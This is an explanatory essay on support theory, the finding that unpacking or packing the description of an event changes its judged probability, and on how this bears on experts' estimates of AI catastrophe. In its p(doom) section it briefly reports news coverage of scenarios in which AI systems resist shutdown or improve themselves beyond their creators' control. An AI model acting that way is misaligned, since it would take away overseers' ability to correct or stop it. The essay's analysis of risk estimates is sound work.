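# Support theory: how the description of an event changes its judged probability, and what this means for estimates of AI catastrophe

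## What it means for a probability to attach to a description

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in 1994, is a psychological account of how people judge probability. Its central idea is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The theory grew out of Tversky's work with Daniel Kahneman on the mental shortcuts people use when they cannot calculate, and researchers have since tested it on students, physicians, lawyers and options traders.

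In the usual illustration, from *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), one group of people put the probability that a death in the United States had a natural cause at 58%. Another group judged the parts of that category separately, giving 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to "other natural causes". These add up to 73%, which is 15 percentage points higher, although the three parts together cover exactly the same deaths as the whole category.

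No participant had to contradict themselves to produce this result, because each answered only one version of the question and the inconsistency is between the groups. We also can't tell from the figures which group came closer to the truth. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine the probability of an uncertain event and only constrains how probabilities relate to one another. A person could coherently believe that 58% of deaths are natural, or that 73% are, but not that natural causes account for 58% of deaths while the separate natural causes add up to 73%.

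### Events, hypotheses and credences

Here, an event is something that happens or fails to happen, however anyone describes it. A hypothesis is a description of an event, not a scientific conjecture. Each hypothesis refers to one event, but one event can have many hypotheses. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) gives two for the same event, "death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident". The first is packed because it names only the whole event, while the second is unpacked because it lists ways the event can come about.

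In this report, judged probability means the number a person gives when asked how likely something is. Credence is the person's degree of belief, which the number may or may not report. Someone who answers "58%" may be reporting an opinion held for years, or may have come up with the figure in the ten seconds after hearing the question. The death study cannot distinguish these cases, and much of the argument about AI estimates depends on the difference.

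In support theory, people always judge the probability of a hypothesis, called the focal hypothesis, by weighing it against an alternative. When someone is asked how likely a death is to be from cancer, the alternative is every other cause of death, a catch-all called the residual. The judged probability is the focal hypothesis's share of the total support, where support is the strength of the evidence the person sees for each hypothesis.

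Standard probability theory, by contrast, is extensional, meaning that a probability depends only on the event and not on how it is worded. The theory treats an event as a set of possibilities. Two dice can total ten in three ways (4 and 6, 5 and 5, 6 and 4), and "a total of ten" picks out the same three throws as "two fives, or a four and a six in either order". Tversky and Kahneman give the extension rule as the most basic law: if A includes every possibility in B, then P(A) ≥ P(B). If A and B are coextensive, meaning that they cover the same possibilities, each includes the other, so P(A) ≥ P(B) and P(B) ≥ P(A), and the two probabilities must be equal.

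Additivity is the companion law for parts. The probability of an event equals the sum of the probabilities of any non-overlapping pieces that together make it up, so for the deaths:

P(natural) = P(cancer) + P(heart attack) + P(other natural)

The answers give 58% for the left side of this equation and 73% for the right. Such judgments are called subadditive because the whole receives a lower probability than the sum of its parts. Judgments are superadditive when the whole receives a higher probability than the sum of its parts, or when a packed description receives a higher probability than an unpacked one.

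The four numbers in the death example belong to four different events (natural death, death from cancer, and so on), so a theorist could keep probabilities attached to events and give up additivity. Such theories exist, but the best known of them predict the opposite pattern from these data. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) notes that Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions implies superadditive judgments, in which the probability of the whole is at least the sum of the probabilities of its parts.

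The cleaner test asks people for a single probability for an unpacked description. In an example from Koehler and colleagues, the packed description "homicide" and the unpacked description "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" are different hypotheses about the same event. A researcher can compare the probabilities people give to these two, or can ask about acquaintances and strangers separately and add up the answers. Support theory predicts that the unpacked description will get at least as much support as the packed one, and that the separate parts will add up to at least as much as the unpacked description. The death study compares only the packed description with the sum of the parts. According to Narens, in *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, the evidence that people judge the unpacked description more probable than the packed one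 is much weaker than the evidence that the separate parts add up to more than the packed description. That matters for AI, where estimates are nearly always a single number for one outcome, not a sum.

### A claim about judgment and a claim about belief

"Probability attaches to descriptions" can mean two things.

The claim that a probability attaches to a description can be psychological or philosophical. The psychological claim is that people give different numbers for the same event when it is described differently, and experiments can confirm this or count against it. The philosophical claim is about what a credence is a credence *in*. On that view, the object of a credence is more finely divided than an event, so believing "homicide" to degree 0.2 and believing "homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger" to degree 0.3 are attitudes to two different objects.

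Koehler and colleagues write that subjective probability attaches to descriptions and not to events, which can sound like a claim about what belief is. But they offer support theory as a descriptive account, and they use descriptions as inputs for a mathematical reason. A function returns only one output for each input, so if the inputs were events, the two homicide descriptions would have to share a number. Using descriptions lets the numbers differ. This implies nothing yet about the nature of belief, just as a thermometer that reads differently in the sun and in the shade doesn't show that the air has two temperatures.

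The motivation for the philosophical claim has little to do with these experiments. Someone who has never heard how many pins stand in a bowling lane could sensibly give "the dice total ten" and "the dice total the number of pins in a bowling lane" different probabilities. Such ignorance is a poor explanation of the death figures, because adults know that cancer is a natural cause of death. So a philosopher could accept that the objects of credence are finer than events and still regard the gap between 58% and 73% as a plain mistake. A psychologist could also document hundreds of such mistakes without taking a position on what beliefs are about.

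Narens takes a position between the two, separating the psychology from the semantics. He assigns each description a semantic representation, which captures its logical relations to other descriptions, and a cognitive representation, which the person builds while judging the probability. "Homicide" and its unpacked version have the same semantic representation but usually different cognitive ones. People can therefore understand that two phrases mean the same event and still have different things in mind when they judge its probability.

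Redelmeier and colleagues compare the effect to the measured length of a coastline, which grows as the map becomes more detailed. The comparison can support either of two views. On one, a person has a single credence that different descriptions measure more or less well, as different maps measure the same coast. On the other, perhaps many people have no single credence about unfamiliar events independent of how they are asked, just as a coastline has no single length independent of the scale of measurement. In the reprinted version of *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (2002) mention a long debate over whether degrees of belief can, or should, follow the calculus of chance. The two questions may have different answers, because even if people's beliefs about some matter really do shift with the wording, coherence may still be the right standard for the numbers they publish.

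### Listing the ways and telling the story

A description can become more detailed by listing several ways an event might happen, or by telling one story of how it happens. Both make the description longer and bring particulars to mind, but they affect probability differently. Adding another way to the list can't lower the probability that at least one of them happens, whereas adding a detail to the story can't raise the probability that the whole story is true.

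The event "tomorrow's noon ferry leaves late" can also be described as "it leaves late because of fog, engine trouble, a shortage of crew, or anything else". The second description is a union of possibilities, and "anything else" makes it cover every late departure, so the two descriptions must have the same probability. Without "anything else", the list may leave out some causes, so its probability can only be equal or lower.

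Suppose fog comes in overnight, the company cancels the morning crossing, the stranded passengers crowd onto the noon boat, and it leaves late. This story is a conjunction, which is true only if every event in it happens, so it leaves out late departures that came about differently. As an invented example, say fog has a 30% chance, a cancelled morning crossing a 50% chance given fog, and a late noon departure an 80% chance given both. The whole story then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 12%. The chance that the noon boat leaves late for any reason must be at least 12%, and is probably a good deal higher. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule: P(A and B) can never exceed P(A) or P(B). A scenario, meaning a specific chain of events leading to an outcome, is always a conjunction, so it is never more probable than the outcome.

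The field's vocabulary can blur the difference between naming more of the ways an event can occur and narrowing the event to one of them. When Redelmeier and colleagues write that an event seems likelier as its description becomes "more specific", they mean the first. Judging the narrower event likelier than the original would be a different error with a different explanation.

Whether a difference between two probabilities is an error also depends on the kind of detail added. A complete list of the ways an event could happen should get the same probability as the bare event, so any difference is incoherent. A scenario describes only one way an outcome could happen, so its probability should be no higher than the outcome's. A person who reads a scenario and then raises their probability for the outcome breaks neither rule. They have changed their mind, perhaps for a good reason, such as learning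 that fog can affect ferries.

Real accounts mix lists and stories. Each item on a list can be a short story, and a scenario that ends "or something along these lines" has become a list. Readers can also treat a vivid story as one entry on a list and fill in the other entries themselves. This is one reason people keep using findings about unions in arguments about scenarios, often without defending the step.

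### Probabilities of doom in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. Hubinger agreed and put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) reports that Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September.

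Researchers use p(doom) as shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) recirculated estimates of 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton called such figures a "gut feeling". Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Part of the spread therefore comes from people talking about different events. Support theory doesn't explain that part, because it concerns how judged probability changes when the same event is described differently.

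Descriptions of both kinds were common that month. Forlini complained that Coxon had been vague and had given no specific examples, which made Coxon's warning close to a pure packed description. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave more detail. It called doom "a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe" and listed engineered weapons and systems that resist shutdown, so its description was a union. A few lines later it described a conjunction, a "nightmare scenario" in which AI improves AI faster than humans can follow until its creators can no longer control it.

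In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, ranked five scenarios roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, and argued that this order also ran from the least to the most probable. The ranking is consistent with the laws of probability, because none of the scenarios is a narrower version of another. The scenario he considered least probable, in which a superintelligence acts in some way nobody can foresee, is close to a residual category, and support theory predicts that people will give such a category a low probability. Walsh also had a separate reason to consider it unlikely, which is that superintelligence may be some distance off. A single ranking cannot show whether his judgment came from that reason or from the vagueness of the description.

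The people whose probabilities circulate most widely have often spent years reading, writing and arguing about detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in the same exchange that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff have seen more evidence, but they have probably also heard more scenarios, and people who were already worried may be more likely to join such a company and stay.

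There are at least three ways to understand a figure like Hubinger's 10%. He may have learned something from the detailed accounts, in which case his number deserves more weight than that of someone who has never encountered them. The accounts may instead add support only at the moment of judgment, because they are easy to recall, in which case a differently worded question on the same afternoon might have drawn a noticeably different answer. Or he may already have held the belief, and the accounts only gave him a way to put a number on it. The death study can't be used to choose between these explanations, because its respondents were judging something that happens every day and is counted in public records, and nobody had first given them an argument.

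## How support theory turns evidence into a probability

A judged probability is the focal hypothesis's share of the total support. Wording can change the probability only by changing that support, which depends on what evidence comes to mind and how much of it the person counts.

### The formula

Every hypothesis A has a support value, s(A), which is zero or more. When a person weighs A against an alternative B, on the understanding that exactly one of them is true, the judged probability of A is

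P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

P(A, B) here means the probability that A holds rather than B, not the probability that both hold. If A has a support of 3 and B has a support of 5, the person will put A at 3/8, or 37.5%. If asked about B instead, they will say 5/8, or 62.5%. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, because the two numerators add up to the shared denominator. Tversky and Koehler call this property binary complementarity.

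Only the ratios between supports affect the answer. Multiplying every support by ten changes no probability, so support has no natural unit. The formula is still testable, because it makes the odds of A over B equal to s(A)/s(B), which means that odds must multiply. Someone whose answers favour A over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, must favour A over C by 6 to 1. If they don't, no support values can fit their answers. *A theory of belief* (Narens, 2003) sets out Tversky and Koehler's theorem that a support scale exists exactly when a person's judgments obey a short list of rules, some of them about odds.

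Narens recounts a survey of lawyers in which complementarity held but additivity failed. In November 1997 Fox and Birke asked 200 practising attorneys about Paula Jones's sexual harassment case against President Clinton, and each attorney judged one possible outcome. The median probability was 20% for a judicial verdict and 75% for "an outcome other than a judicial verdict", for a total of 95%. Other attorneys judged the separate ways of avoiding a verdict, giving 85% to a settlement, 25% to a dismissal, 19% to a withdrawal of the claim and 0% to a grant of immunity by the legislature. Replacing the packed description with these four outcomes raises the total to 149%. The 85% for a settlement also exceeds the 75% for the broader category that contains it, so the answers broke the extension rule between groups as well.

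Complementarity has exceptions. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), whose work Narens describes, asked very hard general-knowledge questions, such as whether gasoline freezes at a higher temperature than alcohol. The judged probabilities of the two opposite answers added up to only about 90%. They explained that people noticed how little evidence they had for the focal hypothesis but not that they had equally little for the alternative. When the question spelled out both possibilities first, the sum rose to about 101%. Brenner and Rottenstreich later proposed asymmetric support theory, in which a hypothesis can have one support value as the focal hypothesis and another as the alternative, so the two probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. Questions about AI catastrophe are also hard, and most people have little evidence to go on, so it would be unsafe to assume that a person's probability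 of catastrophe and their separately asked probability of no catastrophe would add up to 100%.

### Where the support comes from

The formula doesn't specify how a person arrives at s(A). In a passage that Narens quotes, Tversky and Koehler say that support may come from objective data, such as the homicide rate in the relevant population. It may also come from resemblance, as when people judge whether Bill is an accountant by how well his personality fits the stereotype. For an oil spill on the eastern coast before the end of next year, support may depend on how easily similar accidents come to mind, which psychologists call availability. Support may also consist of arguments, such as a juror's reasoning that a guilty defendant wouldn't have reported the crime.

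Some of these routes deserve more trust than others. Ease of recall is a fair guide to frequency because common things are usually easier to remember, but vivid or recent cases are easy to remember too. There are no data on how often AI wipes out a species like ours, so a person's support for that hypothesis must come largely from argument, resemblance to other cases, and what they can recall or imagine. In the formula, a unit of support from a frightening film counts as much as a unit from a sound argument, because the formula describes only how people combine their impressions, not how good those impressions are.

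Support also differs from probability in more than scale. If one suspect becomes more likely to be guilty, the others together must become less likely, but new evidence can lower the support for every suspect at once. Support also differs from the statistician's likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. In one experiment, Koehler and colleagues told people that a student had taken a logic course, and then added a class on comparative government, a summer job with disabled children, a job at an investment bank and an interest in social class. The additions lowered the likelihood of the evidence for every major, because fewer students in any major fit the whole description than have taken logic. Yet the probabilities people gave went up for three of the four majors.

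It would be circular to infer support from someone's probabilities and then use it to explain those same probabilities. Koehler and colleagues avoided this by asking separate groups of people to rate the evidence directly, then checking whether the ratings predicted the probabilities others had given. They acknowledge that the check is imperfect, because people asked to rate "support" in the abstract may just be reporting a probability. In some experiments they therefore asked for more concrete ratings, such as how closely two academic fields are related or how suspicious a suspect seems.

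### What unpacking does to support

So far the formula applies to any two hypotheses, and nothing in it yet says that wording matters. That comes from an extra assumption about packed and unpacked descriptions. In the theory's vocabulary an unpacked description is an "explicit disjunction", because it joins the parts with "or". Take a packed hypothesis A and an unpacked version of it, "B or C". The 1994 theory assumed

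s(A) ≤ s(B or C) = s(B) + s(C)

Unpacking could thus add support but never remove it, and the unpacked description got the full support of its parts. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky then found cases in which people gave "B or C" less than the sum of what they gave B and C. In 1997 they loosened the equality:

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

The inequality on the left, implicit subadditivity, compares a packed description with a list of its parts. The one on the right, explicit subadditivity, compares that list with the parts judged one at a time. The 1994 version of the theory required any gap between the support for a packed description and the total support for its parts to appear as soon as the parts were listed. The 1997 revision weakened this requirement, allowing the list to have no effect and the whole gap to appear only when people judge the parts separately. Neither inequality sets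 a minimum for the support of a packed description, so the theory allows results like the lawyers', in which a category is judged less likely than one of its own members.

Rottenstreich and Tversky also stated a condition that the original theory had assumed. As Narens reports it, the inequalities apply only when the person recognises that B and C together make up A. They don't have to list the parts unprompted. Someone asked about natural sciences may not think of geology, yet agree at once that it is one. For AI catastrophe, the theory therefore covers a person who has always accepted that an engineered pandemic could be a route to it but wasn't thinking of one. If someone had never believed that AI could help to cause a pandemic and a detailed account persuades them, they have learned something about which events belong in the category, and there is no particular reason to credit support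 theory if their probability rises.

Suppose a theatre plans a twelve-week run of a new play, and someone asks how likely the play is to close early. There are three ways this could happen: bad reviews, with a support of 2; the lead actor falling ill, also 2; and trouble with the building, 1. The alternative, a full twelve-week run, has a support of 5. The packed description "closes early" brings only some of these causes to mind and gets a support of 3, while the list of all three, judged as one hypothesis, gets 4.

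| What the person weighs | Support for closing early | Support for the full run | Judged probability of closing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Closes early" | 3 | 5 | 37.5% |
| "Closes early because of reviews, illness or the building" | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| The support of the three causes, added up | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| "Closes early", with the full run unpacked | 3 | 8 | 27% |

The last row applies the same process to the alternative, a full run. If the question describes it as "runs for twelve weeks to full houses, or to half-full houses, or with the help of a grant", its support might rise from 5 to 8. The judged probability of closing early then falls from 3/8 to 3/11, about ten percentage points, because the alternative was described in more detail and not because of any new evidence against closing early.

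The 50% comes from adding supports, not judged probabilities. Comparing each cause separately with the full run gives probabilities of 2/7, 2/7 and 1/6, but their total of about 74% isn't an estimate of anything. The corresponding odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 can be added, and their sum of 1 is equivalent to a probability of 50%. This is why the 1997 theory states its rule in odds.

### Why a list adds support, and why it may add less than its parts

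Koehler and colleagues give two reasons why unpacking might add support. The first is that the list may remind a person of possibilities they would have overlooked. The second is that naming a possibility makes it more prominent, so a person may give its evidence more weight even if they had not forgotten it.

If a list of possibilities reminded a person of a real one they had left out, their later estimate draws on more of what they know and is probably better. If the list only made possibilities they had already considered more vivid, it isn't obvious that either estimate is better. A single rise in judged probability doesn't show which of these happened. An experiment can separate them by giving people the full set of possibilities in advance, so that forgetting can't explain a rise.

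Rottenstreich and Tversky suggested two reasons why an unpacked description might still get less support than its parts get separately. The first is repacking, in which a person who reads "reviews, illness or the building" may merge the list back into the general idea of a play closing early and judge that instead. Most of the extra support then disappears. In the theatre example, complete repacking would bring the support from 4 back down to 3.

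The second is anchoring. People often estimate an unfamiliar quantity by starting from one they already have and adjusting it, and they tend to stop adjusting too soon. Someone judging the three causes together might start from the support for bad reviews, which is 2, adjust upwards for the actor's health and the state of the roof, and stop at 4 when full adjustment would have taken them to 5. Both processes can lead a person to give a list less support than the total for its separate items. Experiments on whether a list raises the judged probability at all have had mixed results, and in some of them the list lowered it.

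### The discounted residual

In the death study, the lawyers' survey and most similar studies, people don't see the alternatives listed. The residual is itself a packed description, which raises the judged probability of the event they are asked about.

Koehler and colleagues measure the loss with a discounting factor, w. If A, B, C and D are the only possibilities, then the support for "not A" is

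s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

where w lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the residual keeps all the support of its members, and a value of 0.5 means that it keeps half. If the four hypotheses have equal support, each gets a judged probability of 1/(1 + 3w), and the four answers add up to

T = 4 / (1 + 3w)

With w = 1 the total is 100%, as it should be. With w = 0.9 it is 108%, and with w = 0.5 it is 160%. The excess grows with the number of possibilities, so ten equally supported hypotheses with w = 0.5 would total 182%. With only two possibilities, the residual contains a single item, so there is nothing to pack. This is why totals can be near 100% for pairs but well above 100% for longer lists.

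The theatre example needs a correction for this. If separate people each judged one cause of early closing against everything else that could happen, and the residuals kept 80% of their support, the answers would be about 24%, 24% and 12%. Those add up to 60%, not 50%. The total is higher than the packed judgment of 37.5% both because packing the description of early closing reduced its support and because packing the alternatives to each cause raised that cause's judged probability. A sum of parts that exceeds the whole therefore doesn't prove that people underrate the whole, since they may be overrating each part.

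Koehler and colleagues suggest that people form a composite picture of the residual and judge how well the evidence fits it, rather than assessing each member and adding up the results. Suppose four employees are the only suspects in a burglary, and the burglar had a key. The key counts against each employee equally, so each should get a probability of 25%. But a person who compares "this employee" with "some other employee" may feel that the key fits both equally well, and count it once on each side when it should count three times for the residual. In the extreme case, each suspect gets 50% and the probabilities add up to 200%.

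"No AI catastrophe" is a residual of the same form. It covers many futures, including ones where the technology stalls, safety research succeeds or governments step in, and the usual question names none of them. If people treat this residual as they treat suspects and causes of death, the usual wording raises their estimates of catastrophe. But "humanity carries on" is also a familiar state with a great deal of direct evidence behind it, and some people may give it full support without thinking of any way it could come about. The arithmetic doesn't show which of these is closer to how people think.

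### When evidence fits everything

If w were a fixed number, making all the evidence stronger would change nothing. Double the support of all four hypotheses and each judged probability stays put, because both halves of the fraction have doubled. Koehler and colleagues proposed that w falls as the focal hypothesis gains support, and for simplicity they made the relation a straight line:

w = 1 − b·s(A)

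where b is a positive constant. Their reasoning was about effort. When the evidence for psychology looks strong, people have little reason to break "not psychology" down into economics, political science and sociology and look at each. When the evidence for psychology is weak, they go looking for where else it might point.

If b = 0.1, four hypotheses with a support of 1 each have w = 0.9, and people will give each of them a probability of 27%. If new evidence raises the support for all four to 5, w drops to 0.5 and each probability rises to 40%. This rise in every probability, from evidence that favours no hypothesis over the others, is called the enhancement effect.

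To test it, Koehler and colleagues had 115 students and staff at Stanford judge how likely an imaginary student was to have a particular major. The major was always economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and the only clue was one course the student had taken. Each participant judged all sixteen combinations of course and major, in a scattered order and with different student names, so that they wouldn't notice which answers should add up to 100%. Another 46 students rated how closely each course subject was related to the social sciences.

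| Course taken | Relatedness to the social sciences (0 to 10) | Total for the four majors |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.31 | 218% |
| Western Civilization | 6.91 | 196% |
| French Literature | 3.36 | 161% |
| Modern Physics | 2.44 | 142% |

Only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less. Unlike the death study, this experiment shows inconsistency within individuals, because each participant judged all four majors. The instructions listed the majors, so forgetting some of them can't be the main reason the totals exceeded 100%. The totals also rose with relatedness, as the enhancement effect requires. A statistics course suits any social scientist, so it is weak evidence of which kind the student is, but people treated it as good evidence for each major.

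The follow-up experiments ruled out some other explanations. One was that people were confusing how many statistics students major in economics with how many economics majors take statistics. When Koehler and colleagues put the reversed question to a new group, the answers were reliably different from the originals. Asking for percentages of students instead of the probability for one student lowered the totals from 187% to 161% for statistics and from 157% to 111% for French literature, but the difference between the courses remained. In the experiment with the logic student, some participants were given "another social science" as the alternative, and others were given the names of the three remaining majors. For judgments based on the logic course alone, naming the majors cut the total from 148% to 134%. The total was still above 100%, which fits the idea that a list judged as a whole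 gets less support than its items get in total when judged separately.

A last experiment used two crime stories, one adapted from a P. D. James novel, in which further clues made nearly all the suspects look guiltier. The sum of the suspects' judged probabilities of guilt rose from 167% to 194% in an embezzlement case and from 143% to 181% in a murder case. The probability fell for only one suspect, an artist who gained an alibi from the new clues. Across all these studies, the enhancement was about a fifth of the total.

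The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence that it follows a straight line. In the college-major experiment, predictions from the line correlated at 0.94 with people's answers, against 0.62 for a constant w, but the typical error was only slightly smaller, at 6.3 percentage points against 7.2. The published ratings show that the formula gets the order mostly right but spreads the answers too far apart. For a political science major who took Western Civilization, it gives 63% and people said 60%. For an economics major who took statistics, it gives 87% and people said 66%. For an economics major who took French literature, it gives 18% and people said 31%. With the crime stories, the formula's typical error was larger than that of a constant w, and the estimate of b wasn't distinguishable from zero.

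Enhancement might affect estimates about AI too. A person could count faster progress in AI as evidence for catastrophe, and also for cured diseases or mass unemployment. If they judge catastrophe on its own after reading about a striking new system, enhancement would raise their estimate even if the news supported every outcome equally. This prediction assumes that they think of the alternative to catastrophe as several outcomes that the news also supports. The students were given a complete list of four majors, but someone thinking about the next decade has to come up with the other outcomes themselves. For many people, faster progress may also be real evidence that catastrophe is likelier, in which case a higher estimate is the right response.

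### Which alternatives lose the most

A single w for the whole residual can't show whether every alternative loses support or only some do. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) gives each alternative its own local weight, so "not A" can keep a different fraction of the support for B than of the support for C.

One study estimated the weights from predictions about the 1998 Oscar for best picture. A control group of students at the University of Waterloo divided 100% among the five nominated films. Other students first judged one film, then divided what was left among the other four. In the control group, *As Good As It Gets* got 12.3% and *Titanic* 56.0%, a ratio of 0.22. Among students who judged *Titanic* first, the figures were 6.0% and 76.9%, a ratio of 0.08. The second ratio is about 36% of the first, so *As Good As It Gets* kept only about 36%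 of its support when it was part of "not *Titanic*".

Sixteen of the twenty local weights were below 1, so films usually lost support when they were grouped into a residual. The losses were largest when the focal film was strong: "not *Titanic*" kept 38% of its members' support, while "not *The Full Monty*" kept 83%. One weakness is that Brenner and Koehler had to drop a further 54 students whose answers didn't add up to 100%, almost all of them from the groups that judged one film first. A later experiment avoided this problem by using a website that rejected answers with the wrong total. College basketball fans judged the last four teams in a championship, and the probabilities of the focal teams still added up to about 130%.

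Brenner and Koehler also fitted a linear model in which an alternative's local weight falls as support for either the focal hypothesis or that alternative increases. The model accounted for 94% to 99.7% of the variation in average answers across six data sets, but in three of them a single constant weight did about as well. Students estimating how many people take each college major didn't discount the alternatives more heavily when the focal hypothesis was stronger.

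Their explanation for the usual pattern is that a strong focal hypothesis changes the question people ask themselves. When an incumbent is up for re-election, people think of reasons he might lose, not reasons each challenger might win. The reasons he might lose support each challenger about equally, so people's judgments don't reflect what distinguishes one challenger from another.

The way a question presents a hypothesis therefore affects its judged probability most when the hypothesis is strong. Students gave *Titanic* 77% when they judged it first, 56% when they judged all five films together, and 46% to 48% when they had first judged another film. *The Full Monty* stayed between 3.5% and 10%. A question about AI can also present catastrophe alone, or as one of several outcomes among which people divide 100%. The students judging the Oscars had a short, complete list of films, but nobody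 has such a list for the future of AI, so the effect sizes won't carry over. If the pattern does, the format should change the answers of people who see a lot of evidence for catastrophe much more than those of people who see hardly any.

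## Experiments in which a fuller description raises or lowers the judged probability

The oldest of these experiments predates support theory by sixteen years and used fault trees, diagrams that engineers often draw to work out how a complicated system might fail. A fault tree sorts the possible causes of failure into branches, but whoever draws it can leave out a cause, by oversight or to save space. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether readers would allow for missing causes.

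### Cars that won't start

Their tree covered the reasons a car might not start. Its seven main branches were a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some used the full tree, while others used a version with three branches removed, so that failures of those kinds belonged under "all other problems".

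Someone who considered only cars, and not the diagram, would move all of those failures into the catch-all. Mechanics with an average of fifteen years' experience moved only some of them. Based on the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree, they should have assigned 44 cases in 100 to the catch-all, but they assigned 22. College students should have assigned about 47 but assigned 14. Both groups assigned the difference to the branches still shown in the diagram.

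The loss looks larger when these figures are converted into support. The odds of the catch-all against the named branches are 0.79 at 44% and 0.28 at 22%. If the named branches had the same support in both trees, the mechanics' catch-all kept only about 36% of its support when its contents were no longer listed separately, and the students' catch-all kept less than a fifth.

Fischhoff and colleagues also report that adding detail to the tree, either throughout or on some branches, had only small effects. But splitting one branch into two made people judge that kind of failure considerably more important. This is some evidence against the idea that detail by itself makes an event seem more likely.

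People may have assigned too little probability to the catch-all for several reasons. They might not have thought of the missing causes. They might have thought of them but placed them in another category, for instance by counting a dead starter motor as an engine problem. Or they might have reasonably assumed that the tree they were given included all the important branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately measured which causes people thought of and how people sorted them. They concluded that biased recall is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about where a cause belongs can add to the problem.

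*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate with pruned trees than people who knew less, though they too failed to adjust completely. The gap between the mechanics and the students fits that pattern.

### Diagnoses without a line of their own

Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old Hollywood actress who arrives at the emergency department after twelve hours of pain in the lower right part of her abdomen, four weeks after her last period. Half the doctors divided a total probability of 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half divided it among those three options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

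With the short list, "none of the above" got 50%. With the long list, the three added diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" got 69% in total. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Since the answers had to total 100%, ectopic pregnancy must have fallen from about 19% to about 15%, so most of the 19-point increase came from gastroenteritis.

Appendicitis is the textbook cause of pain in that spot, so probably few of the doctors with the short list had forgotten it. More likely, they gave it less weight when it wasn't listed separately.

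Another of the experiments rules out forgetting more firmly. At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old retired farmer who had been admitted with a heart attack and was otherwise in fair condition. Each physician judged the probability of one of four prognoses. The average answers were 14% for dying during the admission, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years, which add up to 164%. The four prognoses cover consecutive periods, and any physician knows that a patient who survives this year may die in a later one.

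Every group of physicians also gave its prognosis a higher probability than the frequency in the medical literature. The total exceeded 100% here because the physicians overestimated each part, and there is no evidence that anyone underestimated a whole.

In the last experiment, which concerned a decision, Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students in Toronto about a 43-year-old journalist with lupus, a two-day fever and a headache. One version of the case ended with the remark that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other version listed sinusitis and four other diagnoses, among them a bleed around the brain and an infection inside the skull. Of the students who read the longer list, 32% would have ordered a CAT scan of the head, compared with 20% of those who read only about sinusitis.

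### Asking as a hint

People don't often ask about things they consider impossible. When a senior doctor asks a junior one whether a patient might have an ectopic pregnancy, the junior doctor can infer that there is some reason to suspect it. Participants in an experiment may likewise raise their estimate because they think the experimenter knows something. If so, the higher estimate is a sensible response to evidence and has little to do with how people build up support.

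Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such inferences may contribute, but give three reasons why the inferences can't be the full explanation. One is that a hint should raise the judged probability of whatever the question names, even when there are only two possibilities. To test this, they gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so neither group seems to have inflated its answer.

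That reply is weaker than it looks, because a total near 100% could be partly a product of asking for numbers. According to *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, a person who has to give a number is in effect dividing a 100-point scale between two hypotheses. This draws attention to the hypothesis the question left out and makes the person more likely to weigh the evidence for both. The total could therefore hide the influence of a hint that would have had an effect with a longer list of outcomes. Totals can also fall short of 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz got about 90% with their question about the freezing points of gasoline and alcohol, and a hint from the experimenter would have pushed that total up.

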